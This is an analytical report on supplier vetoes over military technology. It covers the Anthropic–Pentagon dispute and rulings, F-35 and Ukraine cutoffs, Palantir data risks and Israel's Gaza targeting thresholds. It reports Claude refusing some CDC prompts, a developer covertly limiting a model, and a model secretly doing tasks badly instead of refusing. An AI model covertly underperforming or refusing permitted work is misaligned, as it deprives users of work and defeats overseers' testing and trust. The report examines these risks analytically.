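On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation, and press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question created serious doubt about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

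Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have tried to stop anything. Still, a commander who depends on a tool has reason to worry when its maker asks questions, and that worry can affect plans even if the maker never refuses.

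Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin thought these threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

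Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Claude. On March 4 Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

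### What Anthropic could do to a model it had delivered

Michael's memo in support of the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". Its head of public sector work testified that once a model is on a national security system, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read users' prompts. A deployed model is also static. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they replace the old one.

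This testimony came from an interested party, but the government submitted nothing to rebut it. By August its lawyers had stopped relying on the back-door claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

Their remaining concern was that, before delivery, Anthropic could secretly train a new version to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments, and the Pentagon might not notice. Lin answered that the department controls when it installs a new model and had not explained why its tests would miss such a change. She also observed that many technology vendors could try to hide something in an update. That is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it does not make the general risk small, because nobody can test a large language model on every request it might receive.

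An episode in June 2026 gives the Pentagon's concern some support. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had covertly limited how well a new public model, Claude Fable 5, could be used for AI research. The company withdrew the policy a day after the model's release. The episode shows that a developer can limit a product without telling its users, although the restriction had nothing to do with weapons and the Pentagon had not tested the model for its own networks.

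### The August 27 ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had acted without first giving the company a chance to respond. The law in her case, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it to cover covert acts, which don't include a vendor openly insisting on a contract term.

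Lin set aside the designation under that law and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but gave it no right to stay in military systems or to set conditions on their use.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, argued that Lin had undervalued the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a provider its missions depend on.

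### The September 25 ruling and the dissent

A federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April, the court had refused to suspend it while the case went on. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

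On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law is broader than the one Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

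The majority did not consider the absence of a kill switch decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. The Pentagon could keep an old model that the company can no longer alter, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case in the record, from 2025, the commercial model, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

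The majority also worried about overly constrained AI "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On free speech, it disagreed with Lin about the Pentagon's motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

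Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", Congress meant it to cover intentional subversion and deceit, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

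The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different laws, and Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she applied. The courts also largely agree on the technical facts, which are that Anthropic has no control over a model in use but a great deal over the next one. The majority is right that training is a form of control, but every company that trains a model for the Pentagon has that control, so a designation based on it alone would apply to all of them. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing openly. Its refusal made the risk visible to the Pentagon, and Henderson thought the law should protect that refusal.

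Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government separately appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Unless a court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

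### Hosted services and installed models

These disputes differ mainly in where the product runs. Starlink and Azure are hosted services, which work only while the supplier gives the customer access to its satellites or data centers. Claude Gov is a finished model that runs on systems the government controls or has approved. The table shows what each arrangement usually lets a supplier do, although a contract can change some of this.

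| Supplier's action | Hosted service | Model installed on a government network |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the customer | Possible at once, for one account or one area | Not possible for the developer, though whoever runs the network can do it |
| See what the customer does | Partly, through accounts, traffic and billing records | Usually not |
| Change how the product behaves | Possible on any day, perhaps without notice | Requires a new model, which the customer can test and reject |
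| Walk away | The service ends | The old model keeps working but ages |

A military that loses its supplier can keep fighting with its installed model for months at least, and use that time to test a replacement, because the model goes out of date gradually. Its training data won't cover a missile that an enemy fields the year after training ends, so users will have to supply that information. Over time, rivals' newer models will outperform it, and the military may find flaws that only the developer could train out.

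A company that operates a government cloud could in principle stop a model installed there, even if the model's developer can't reach it. Claude reached the Pentagon through partner platforms and cloud providers. To rule out a sudden cutoff by a company, the military would have to control the data center, the accounts and the platform as well as the model.

The same distinction affects how a refusal would look to a soldier. Soldiers would notice if a hosted service disappeared. If a developer had trained a model to refuse certain tasks, they might use it for a year without finding out, until someone asked for one of those tasks. A model could also do such tasks badly instead of refusing, which would be harder to detect.

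### Why a veto is not command

A company that can refuse or withdraw service has a veto, which is one part of effective control. It can prevent or slow an action, but it cannot choose a different one and have soldiers carry it out. Musk could leave Sevastopol without coverage, but he couldn't send the sea drones to another port. If Anthropic declined to build a model for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still build those weapons with another company's model.

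The strength of a veto depends on how soon the customer can replace what it has lost. Google gave nine months' notice and Unit 8200 had weeks to move its files, so neither refusal stopped much. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. But Starlink's users had no alternative during a battle. A plotter who depended on a hosted service would be most vulnerable to a refusal in the first hours, before anyone could arrange a substitute.

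Governments can also retaliate against a company that refuses. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation and then tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Other suppliers will have noticed, whatever the courts decide. If they respond by accepting "any lawful use" without conditions, fewer outsiders will be willing to refuse an improper order, even though some will still have the technical means to do so.

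Preventing suppliers from refusing or cutting off service would help a lawful commander, who needs equipment that works when the country is under attack and should not have to negotiate with an executive over each mission. It would also help a commander who was trying to seize power and had taken over the offices that decide what counts as lawful. If suppliers keep a veto, the people who hold it must tell the two commanders apart. No voter chose these people, and they may know little about the operation.

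A company comes closest to commanding forces when it cuts off service selectively. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected Russian troops under new rules that let registered Ukrainian units keep their service. If a country's own forces split during a coup attempt, a supplier that served only one side might help decide the outcome without giving any orders. Soldiers or armed machines on that side would still have to do the fighting, and the government that licenses the company might order it to serve the other side.

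## What supplier states can withhold

A state that exports weapons can refuse to deliver or support them, and its export laws oblige its companies to comply. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air-defense missiles. Washington stopped Turkey from collecting jets it had already paid for, and Turkish companies lost their work making parts, according to Trevithick and Rogoway's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (2025).

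Countries that already fly the F-35 worry about whether Washington could disable aircraft parked on their own bases. The F-35 has a pilot, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. But it depends heavily on American data and software, and officials and analysts in several countries have publicly debated what would happen without them.

### What an F-35 needs from the United States

Before a flight, ground crews load a mission data file onto the jet. The file describes the radars and missiles the jet may encounter, so its software can recognize their signals and planners can route the jet around them. If an enemy fields a new radar that isn't in the file, the pilot may get no useful warning.

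A US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for most foreign operators, who pay all the unit's costs. US policy forbids these operators to run independent tests outside the continental United States. Some allies write their own files, but at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Australia, Britain and Canada share a laboratory there, which lets them reprogram the data for "sovereign missions", according to an official quoted by Janes. Air Combat Command reported that an Italian team of eight trained at the same base to produce Italy's files. After a break with Washington, these allies would keep their expertise but lose access to the laboratory. Replacing it would be hard. In 2020 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, found that even the main US laboratory lacked the equipment to test the files fully against current threats.

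The files reach the jet through a logistics network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with a successor, ODIN. The same network orders parts, tracks maintenance and brings back the intelligence that the jet's sensors collect. Several countries have built firewalls that protect national secrets by limiting what leaves their territory, but they still need the network.

Spare parts and repairs create a more ordinary kind of dependence. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, seals many of the electronic boxes because of export controls, and operators must send them to designated facilities for repair. The company also kept much of the technical data customers would need to do the repairs themselves. *Allvin* (Losey 2025) reports that even US Air Force officials say the missing data rights have slowed repairs, and that they promised not to repeat the mistake with the next fighter, the F-47.

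Software keys probably stop a buyer from getting around a supplier's restrictions by changing the software. Secure military systems generally run a program only if it carries a valid digital signature, which the developer creates with a secret key. If somebody changes the program, the signature no longer matches, and only a holder of the key can make a new one. The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) infers that the F-35 works this way, though the details are secret.

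That article was a reply to Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defense, who had said in February 2026 that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone. He gave no details and may have been speaking loosely. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, raised a more practical objection than the one about the keys. Cracking the software would not produce spare parts, and it could prompt the United States to stop supplying them.

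### The kill switch

In March 2025, European newspapers began asking whether the United States could turn off an ally's F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said he had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defense ministry said nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defense. On March 18, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said, "There is no kill switch" (quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*). By then, two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their future fighter needs, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

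These officials all had a reason to be reassuring, because their governments were selling the jet or had committed to buying it. But the independent analysts agreed with them. Trevithick and Rogoway found no evidence of a switch, and The Aviationist called the idea an oversimplification. An outsider who can't inspect the code can't rule out a hidden function, but a supplier wouldn't need one to make the jets much less useful.

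The jets would still fly on the first day after a cutoff, using the latest mission data and the parts in stock. Suppose an air force has 40 jets, and each week a sealed component that only a foreign facility can repair fails in one more jet. With no spares of that component, half the fleet would be grounded after 20 weeks. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded jets, but those jets would then be harder to return to service. Meanwhile, the mission data would go out of date as the enemy moved or modified its radars, giving commanders more reason to keep the remaining jets at home.

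Trevithick and Rogoway expect such a fleet to become unusable "quickly", while The Aviationist predicts a "gradual erosion of capability". Both are inferences, since no country has yet lost support for F-35s already in service. Part shortages keep many American F-35s on the ground, which makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how fast it would be. Iran's F-14 fighters are a reason for some caution. The United States stopped supporting them after the 1979 revolution, and Iran kept some flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own. But the F-14 didn't need regular data files from the United States, and F-35 parts would be much harder to copy.

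Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, thinks the debate is too narrow because a European air force that relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, satellite surveillance and munitions would have worse problems than its F-35 software. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

Israel is the only known operator permitted to fly F-35s outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install software it has written itself, and do heavy maintenance entirely at home. Much of the other buyers' dependence therefore comes from the terms of sale rather than the engineering. A country can negotiate better terms if it has enough influence in Washington and engineers who can do the work. Israel still needs parts from abroad, so if supplies were cut off, it could keep its jets flying longer than other buyers could, but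 not indefinitely.

### The March 2025 cutoff of Ukraine

The United States has withheld intelligence from an army at war. After President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, quarreled at the White House on February 28, 2025, Washington froze military aid, and on March 5 it stopped sharing intelligence. The next day Ukrainian forces lost access to Maxar satellite images they had been getting through the US government, a military source told Seyler (2025).

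The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency confirmed that it had suspended Ukraine's access to its main portal for commercial imagery, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). The restrictions probably covered only imagery shared through US government programs. Maxar said this of its own limits in Kyiv Independent's *Maxar Technologies reportedly restricts Ukraine's access to satellite imagery*, and industry sources told Breaking Defense that their companies could still photograph Ukraine. Some accounts, including Grey Dynamics' *US Temporary Withdrawal of Intelligence Support to Ukraine*, state instead that Washington blocked commercial companies from supplying Kyiv at all.

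Accounts differ on whether the pause also covered warnings of Russian attacks. Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) cites a New York Times report that it did. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing* reports that US officials insisted they were not withholding information Ukraine needed to defend itself and that Starlink was still working.

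The effects of the pause are known only from people's accounts. Kyiv Independent's *'We will adapt' — Ukraine's soldiers say after US intel cut* (2025) reports that within days the Ukrainian military said it had seen little change at the front, though officials and experts expected cities and infrastructure to suffer more. Valeriy Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told the Times that losing the imagery was not critical because European companies also had satellites, though some were not suited to tracking troops. RBC-Ukraine's *Intel chief outlines Ukraine's critical reliance* cites Western media reports that the worst damage was in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine was holding a shrinking piece of territory. Russian and North Korean troops had been advancing there before the pause, so it is hard to know how much the missing intelligence contributed.

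The freeze on weapons would have taken much longer to affect the fighting. Arms already under contract would have kept arriving for years, and deliveries from American stockpiles typically took about eight months, according to CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*. CSIS also asked whether Washington would let Europe pass on American equipment and intelligence. Supplier states usually keep the right to approve such transfers, so a friendly third country may not be able to fill the gap.

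Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, said the suspension could end once Zelenskyy showed enough willingness to discuss peace, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. On March 11, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia accepted it too, and the United States resumed aid and intelligence sharing, ending an intelligence pause of about six days. Zelenskyy had other reasons to repair relations, including the loss of weapons aid, so the intelligence cutoff alone may not have produced the concession.

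European governments then tried to reduce Ukraine's dependence on American intelligence. In January 2026, President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, according to UNN's *Ukraine can reduce dependence on US intelligence in a few months*. Two months earlier, NATO official James Appathurai had called American capabilities "irreplaceable" in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Allies explore how to replace U.S. intelligence if Washington cuts Ukraine off* (2025). Both could be right, because France could supply most of the intelligence while the United States supplies the parts Ukraine most needs.

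### October 2026

By August 2026, the United States had resumed full intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War said this intelligence was making Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia significantly more effective (Euromaidan Press, *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*). The relationship broke down again in October. On October 13, Zelenskyy said Washington had threatened to halt the sharing unless Ukraine stopped hitting Russian oil refineries (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*). He also said Western partners had given no advance warning of a Russian missile strike that day. Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *US is still sharing intel with Kyiv, Trump says*). Zelenskyy told NBC News that the warnings had returned by October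 18 (Zoria, 2026, *Ballistic missile warnings are back, but the Starlink cap stays, Zelenskyy says*).

A second restriction took effect on October 15, this time on Starshield, a military version of Starlink that Elon Musk says the US government owns and controls. The network began dropping the data connection of any terminal moving faster than 160 kilometers per hour. Ukraine had been using Starshield to steer interceptor drones toward Russian attack drones that fly at more than 400 kilometers per hour, and the interceptors could no longer fly fast enough without losing their connection. ABC News' *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026) reported that the cap also slowed other drones at the front, making them easier to shoot down.

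Ukraine's government could not find out who had ordered the limits. Trump said that he hadn't and that Musk probably hadn't either. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, report that sources told Reuters the order had come from inside the White House. Reports also conflict on whether the limits have ended. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, reports that Ukraine's defense ministry announced on October 24 that they were gone. A month later, Vivdych (2026), in *US wants Ukraine's strikes closer to the front*, cited a Ukrainian military news site that described them as unresolved.

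Those who imposed the cap could do more than withhold the service. They left it on and changed one number, which forced Ukrainian crews to fly their drones differently, but they still could not choose where the drones went. Nobody has shown that the cap was meant to stop the refinery strikes. If it was, it was poorly suited to that purpose, because a Ukrainian presidential adviser said that the drones attacking refineries don't use Starshield.

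### Military data on another country's platform

NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of a version of Maven on March 25, 2025, two weeks after the intelligence pause ended. The alliance's operational headquarters planned to start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Palantir "developed, delivered and implemented" the system, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). European members therefore plan operations on an American company's software, though an American general has always led that headquarters.

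Switzerland, which is not in NATO, made the opposite choice. The Swiss magazine Republik used freedom-of-information requests to obtain an internal army report on Palantir. The report warned that the American government and its intelligence services could get access to sensitive data. The defense ministry later called this a "precautionary risk assessment", according to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*. Harici's *Palantir sues Swiss magazine over reports of military data security concerns* recounts that the army's general staff advised against the software and that Palantir lobbied for seven years without winning a contract with a Swiss federal body.

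Palantir says that the army's claim has no basis and that its customers fully control their data. In January 2026 it sued the magazine Republik in Zurich to make it publish Palantir's reply, but did not sue for defamation. The European Federation of Journalists called the suit an attempt to silence reporting, according to *The Hat in the Square*, a Fair Observer opinion article that sides with the magazine.

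US intelligence agencies could more realistically get an army's data from Palantir's systems when the company hosts the data or its engineers can log in. The experts cited by Republik thought it would be technically impossible to keep data in those systems from the agencies, but that is too strong for software that an army runs on its own isolated network. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even when the servers are abroad. No public case shows them using it to read a foreign army's Palantir data.

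Britain accepted the risk when its Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million at the end of 2025 without a competition. Labour lawmaker Clive Lewis has cited the Swiss assessment to argue that the company deserves more suspicion. Germany's armed forces took a middle course with another American supplier, Google. In 2025 their IT company, BWI, ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in BWI's own data centers with no connection to Google or the internet. Google should be unable to read the data stored there or switch off the service, but the Germans will still want its updates.

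Several governments sought more independence in 2026. Canada was still reviewing its F-35 purchase, having ordered the review in March 2025 amid trade disputes with Washington. The European Union is developing IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites for secure government and military communications, but it isn't due to operate until 2030, according to The Defense Post. Britain, Italy and Japan are building a fighter together, but it is still years away. For most of these countries, the F-35 and American satellites will remain the best available options for some time.

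### What a faction would need from abroad

If part of a buyer's military tried to seize power, it would have to consider how the foreign supplier might react and how soon any reaction would take effect.

| What the supplier withholds | When the buyer would feel it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons not yet delivered | At once, but existing forces are unaffected | Case: Turkey, 2019 |
| Intelligence and imagery | Within hours or days | Case: Ukraine, March 2025 |
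| Full use of a satellite link | At once | Case: Ukraine, October 2026 |
| New mission data | When an enemy changes its radars | Inference |
| Spare parts and repairs | Over weeks or months | Inference, supported by shortages in the US fleet |
| New software signed with the supplier's key | Over months or years | Inference from how secure systems usually work |
| Protection of data from the supplier's government | Perhaps never, because access could be secret | Inference from US law |

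The slow items would matter little during a coup that lasted a weekend. Officers who captured an F-35 base could fly the jets the next morning without Washington's help, provided they had pilots, fuel and munitions. They would need the supplier's consent later if they relied on the same equipment to stay in power. Even then, a supplier may give way. After Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the United States suspended deliveries of F-16 fighters and other large weapons that October. It released them in March 2015, when Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the takeover, was president.

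A faction that relied on drones steered over a foreign satellite link would need the supplier to tolerate its use of the link from the first hour, but it might not need active support. A foreign government that was slow to understand events, or unsure which side was lawful, could help the plotters by doing nothing.

If a buyer's army split, a supplier state, like a company, could serve only one side and send it intelligence on the other's movements. This is an inference from what the United States did to Ukraine's whole force, since no case described here involved such a split. If Ukraine's president could not establish in the October dispute who in Washington had capped his drones, a loyal commander in the middle of a coup might not be able to either, and the plotters might need only one sympathetic official in Washington.

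National control of the software would remove that foreign veto, but it would not protect a government from its own officers. In a country with arrangements like Israel's, the people who can rewrite a jet's software serve in the same military as any plotters, who could try to recruit them or give them orders.

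## Who set the targeting thresholds in Gaza

Israel's military builds much of its own targeting software. The engineers who write it, the analysts who use it and the commanders who approve strikes all serve in the same forces, so in the Gaza war the military largely chose the settings itself.

The war began on October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of the Israeli bombing that followed, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count includes civilians and fighters.

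Two investigations supply most of the public evidence about how Israel chose its targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had worked with the targeting systems. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley 2024) presents the findings of a New York Times team that interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. Most of these sources spoke anonymously.

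### What the systems do

+972's sources said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

Human Rights Watch (2024) links Lavender to a tool that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described in a February 2023 lecture. The tool used positive unlabeled learning, in which engineers start with a list of suspected militants and a much larger population about whom they have no such information. The algorithm identifies features that people on the list share, then ranks everyone else by resemblance to them. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, gives examples of such features, including membership in a chat group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address.

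The score therefore depends heavily on who is on the first list. A source who worked with the data science team told +972 that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would have raised the scores of police officers and civil defense workers with similar calling habits before anyone set a threshold.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings and other structures as targets. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch cites, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that Israel hits to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. The system's main user is a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, which the military created to build a bank of targets before a war, according to RUSI's *Israel's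 Targeting AI*. Another system, Fire Factory, helps plan the airstrikes and was first used in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the military has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its technical details.

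Kingsley describes Lavender more modestly, as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's own description. The two accounts may be compatible, since a database can store a score beside each name, and an officer who only looked up names might never learn how they were added.

### The score that marked a person as a militant

In the 2023 lecture, the Unit 8200 officer, whom +972 calls "Col. Yoav", said that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. It is unclear whether "we" meant his data scientists, the intelligence officers they served, or both.

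A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list included many police and civil defense workers.

No published account gives the cutoff score or names anyone with the authority to change it. Most likely, Unit 8200's engineers built the ranking and intelligence officers moved the cutoff to meet a demand from their superiors.

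Some of these decisions were made at a surprisingly low level. One officer told +972 that he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. He said senior officers didn't make such decisions.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and judged that it was wrong about 10 percent of them. The army then approved the system for general use. If that error rate held for all 37,000 people on Lavender's list, about 3,700 were there by mistake.

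The true number could be quite different. The sample measured accuracy at one threshold, and the error rate was probably higher among the people added when officers lowered it. +972 mentions no second sample. The result also depended on whether the checkers counted, for example, a Hamas police officer as a correct identification. The military denied to +972 that such a kill list existed.

### The number of civilians a strike could kill

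The evidence on civilian casualties is much firmer because Kingsley and his colleagues verified the military's orders with officers who knew their content. At 1 p.m. on October 7, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The military already had four levels of permitted risk, which allowed zero, five, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. The order made 20 the standard limit.

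A second order, issued at 10:50 p.m. on October 8, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians in total each day. Military officials called this a precaution that limited the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read the cap as a quota. The leadership removed the cap two days after the order.

The two investigations agree on the general pattern but differ on details.

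| Target and period | Kingsley | +972 Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Often zero, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Zero for low-ranking militants |
| Low-ranking militant, first week | Up to 20 | Up to 15 or up to 20, depending on the source |
| Low-ranking militant, later in October 2023 | Up to 20 | Down to 5, then up again |
| Low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat, from November 5 | More than 10 required special permission | Lower at some later point, with no date |
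| Senior commander | More than 100 on a few occasions | More than 100 on several occasions, and about 300 in one case |

Kingsley's and +972's figures for October may differ because their sources worked in different places. A headquarters or target room could have set a stricter limit than the general order required, and an officer there would remember the local limit. Kingsley's figures are the better guide to official policy, while +972's may be accurate for where its sources worked.

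For comparison, +972 cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State. He said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

Kingsley does not say who signed the October 7 order. Herzi Halevi was then chief of staff, and an order of this kind would normally go out through the General Staff's Operations Directorate. Senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, had to approve strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians.

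Military lawyers seem to have accepted the new limits without setting them. An officer in a target room told +972 that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many expected civilian deaths. A lawyer often sits in the group that is supposed to review each planned strike. But the law of armed conflict is vague about how many civilian deaths are excessive, which gives commanders wide discretion.

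### The software that counted the civilians

A limit of 20 restrains a commander only if someone can estimate how many people are in the building. Kingsley reports that officers routinely relied on a crude model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone activity in each with prewar levels to estimate how many residents had left. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

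On November 16, 2023, Israel struck a house in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. If the phone data indicated that four-fifths of the district had left, the model would have predicted about three people in the house. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering there and at least 42 died. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel.

Data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 supports this part of the testimony. The data was in the source code of the military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. It divided Gaza into the same 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm what the military used the data for.

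The estimate could also go out of date before the bomb fell. In the +972 investigation, which Green Social Thought republished in full, an officer describes a man whom the system located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere, and two other families were inside.

Senior American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the model in November 2023, and Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, they got little or no response for at least several weeks. The people who chose the model and those who kept using it therefore influenced how many civilians a strike could kill, even though the official limit stayed the same.

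### The checks before approval

In earlier wars, an intelligence officer had to gather evidence that a person was a senior militant, find his home and establish when he was there. +972's sources said that after the accuracy sample, they only had to confirm that a low-ranking target from Lavender's list was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, since recognizing a male voice does not take long.

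This check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. B. said a common mistake was to bomb a militant's son or brother who was now using the militant's phone.

Kingsley found less uniform practice. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied by unit. Some units would confirm a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

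The two investigations disagree about who had control. +972 describes a decision by the army to let everyone use Lavender's lists with almost no checking. Kingsley reports that units chose their own standards under heavy pressure for targets, and that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a set number each day, according to five officers. His account more likely describes the whole force, because the Times spoke to many more people in more places. It is also compatible with +972's, since a general permission to use the lists could have led some units to drop their checks while others kept them.

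The military also collected less information after strikes. +972's sources said the military stopped checking whether strikes on low-ranking targets had killed the intended person or how many others had died. Eleven officers told the Times that even in formal reviews, the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead.

The table sets out who is reported to have controlled each threshold. The entry on who set Lavender's score is partly inference.

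| Threshold | Who set it | Who changed it | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender score | Unit 8200's data scientists and intelligence officers, in unclear proportions | Intelligence officers under pressure to supply targets | Analysts and officers in target rooms |
| Civilian deaths per strike | The military leadership, with lawyers' approval according to +972 | The military leadership, most clearly on November 5, 2023 | Mid-ranking officers, with generals or politicians above the limit |
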